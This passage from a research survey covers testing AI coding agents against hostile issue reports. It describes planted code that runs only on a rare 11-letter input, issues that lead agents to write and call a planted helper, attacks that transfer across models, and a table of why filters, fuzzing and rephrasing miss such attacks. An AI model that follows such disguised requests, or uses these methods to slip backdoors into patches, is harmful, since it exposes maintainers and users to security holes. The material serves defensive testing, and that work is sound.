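Fuzzing and differential testing transfer well because they test what a program does, regardless of what the issue said, but they need some adjustment for deliberate attacks. SWExploit's planted code ran only if the input began with 11 particular letters. A fuzzer trying random lowercase letters would match them about once in 3.7 quadrillion attempts. A fuzzer that first extracts the strings the program compares with its input could find the right letters much sooner.

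Chen and colleagues suggest looking directly at the paths a patch adds. One option is symbolic execution, which works out what input would lead the program down each path. Another is to require tests that run every new branch. That rule would at least draw attention to a branch that no ordinary input reaches, though an attacker could also use the issue to ask the agent for a harmless-looking test.

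Differential testing needs something to compare the patch with. Benchmarks provide the developers' fix, but an open bug doesn't have one yet. A maintainer can still compare the patched program with the old one and check whether every difference relates to the reported bug. On the report server, this could expose patch B if one of the inputs requested a file outside the folder.

Tests for prompt injection transfer fairly directly. Hu and colleagues built one by adding commands to SWE-bench issues, and it shows whether an agent will act on a stranger's unrelated command. To cover hostile issues, the test also needs requests that look like part of the repair and a score that accounts for whether the patch passes.

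*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose agents by keeping the user's task and the definition of unsafe behaviour fixed while an attacker gradually changes the files, tools and stored notes around the agent. This attack succeeded in 85.0% of cases. It beat attacks that changed only the instructions by about two percentage points in simple settings and 17 in the most complex ones. The tasks weren't bug fixes, and an issue author can't change most of what this attacker changed. But the results suggest that a tester who changes only the issue could miss many failures in a large repository, where an attacker may be able to influence other files.

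The most successful method borrowed from other fields is probably practicing on a substitute model. Attackers of image classifiers often train one, find an input that fools it, and then use that input on the real target. Xu and colleagues cite work in which this fooled commercial services at least 80% of the time.

Hostile issues carry over between models too. The SWEADV issues, which had all worked on a stand-in agent, got three other models to write and call the planted helper function in 75% to 82% of cases. Part of the drop from 100% may be due to randomness, because each issue had to work on the stand-in only once and might have failed on a second run. The issues probably carry over so well because they are plain requests that any competent model can understand.

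The stand-in and the three targets all used mini-SWE-agent, so the experiment shows that hostile issues transfer between models but doesn't test whether they transfer between scaffolds. The scaffold could matter a good deal. In the OpenART experiments, the choice of agent software explained a further 7.6% of the variation in attack success after the researchers controlled for the model and the agent's performance on normal tasks. A tester who wants to know whether an issue would work on an unknown project should therefore vary the scaffold as well as the model.

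### Methods and repairs

| Method | What it assumes | What breaks on patches | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content filter | Dangerous requests sound dangerous | A hostile issue can read like routine maintenance | Check what the patch does, whatever the issue sounds like |
| Perplexity filter | Attack text looks strange | Language models write smooth hostile issues | Don't use it as a test of safety |
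| Rephrasing | New wording disrupts the attack | The request survives a good paraphrase | Separate the bug from other requests, and have a maintainer approve those |
| Chatbot jailbreaks | Refusal is the main obstacle | The agent can comply and still write code that fails | Search for text that meets all four conditions |
| Red-teaming of code generation | Risky code is enough | The bug remains, or nothing calls the risky code | Give the attacker feedback on tests and reachability |
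| Small perturbations | Small edits keep the meaning | One changed word can break or reverse a program | Limit changes in behaviour, not in text |
| Grading by text | Similar code does similar things | Two missing lines can open a security hole | Run functional tests and an exploit |
| Fuzzing | Random inputs will reach the fault | Planted code can wait for one rare input | Target the new branches and add security rules |
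| Differential testing | A trusted version exists | An open bug has no reference fix | Compare with the old program and review each difference |
| Prompt-injection tests | The injected command is unrelated to the task | A hostile request can look like part of the repair | Add such requests and score the patch too |
| Practice on a stand-in | Different agents react alike | Little, between models; the evidence covers one scaffold | Test on several scaffolds |
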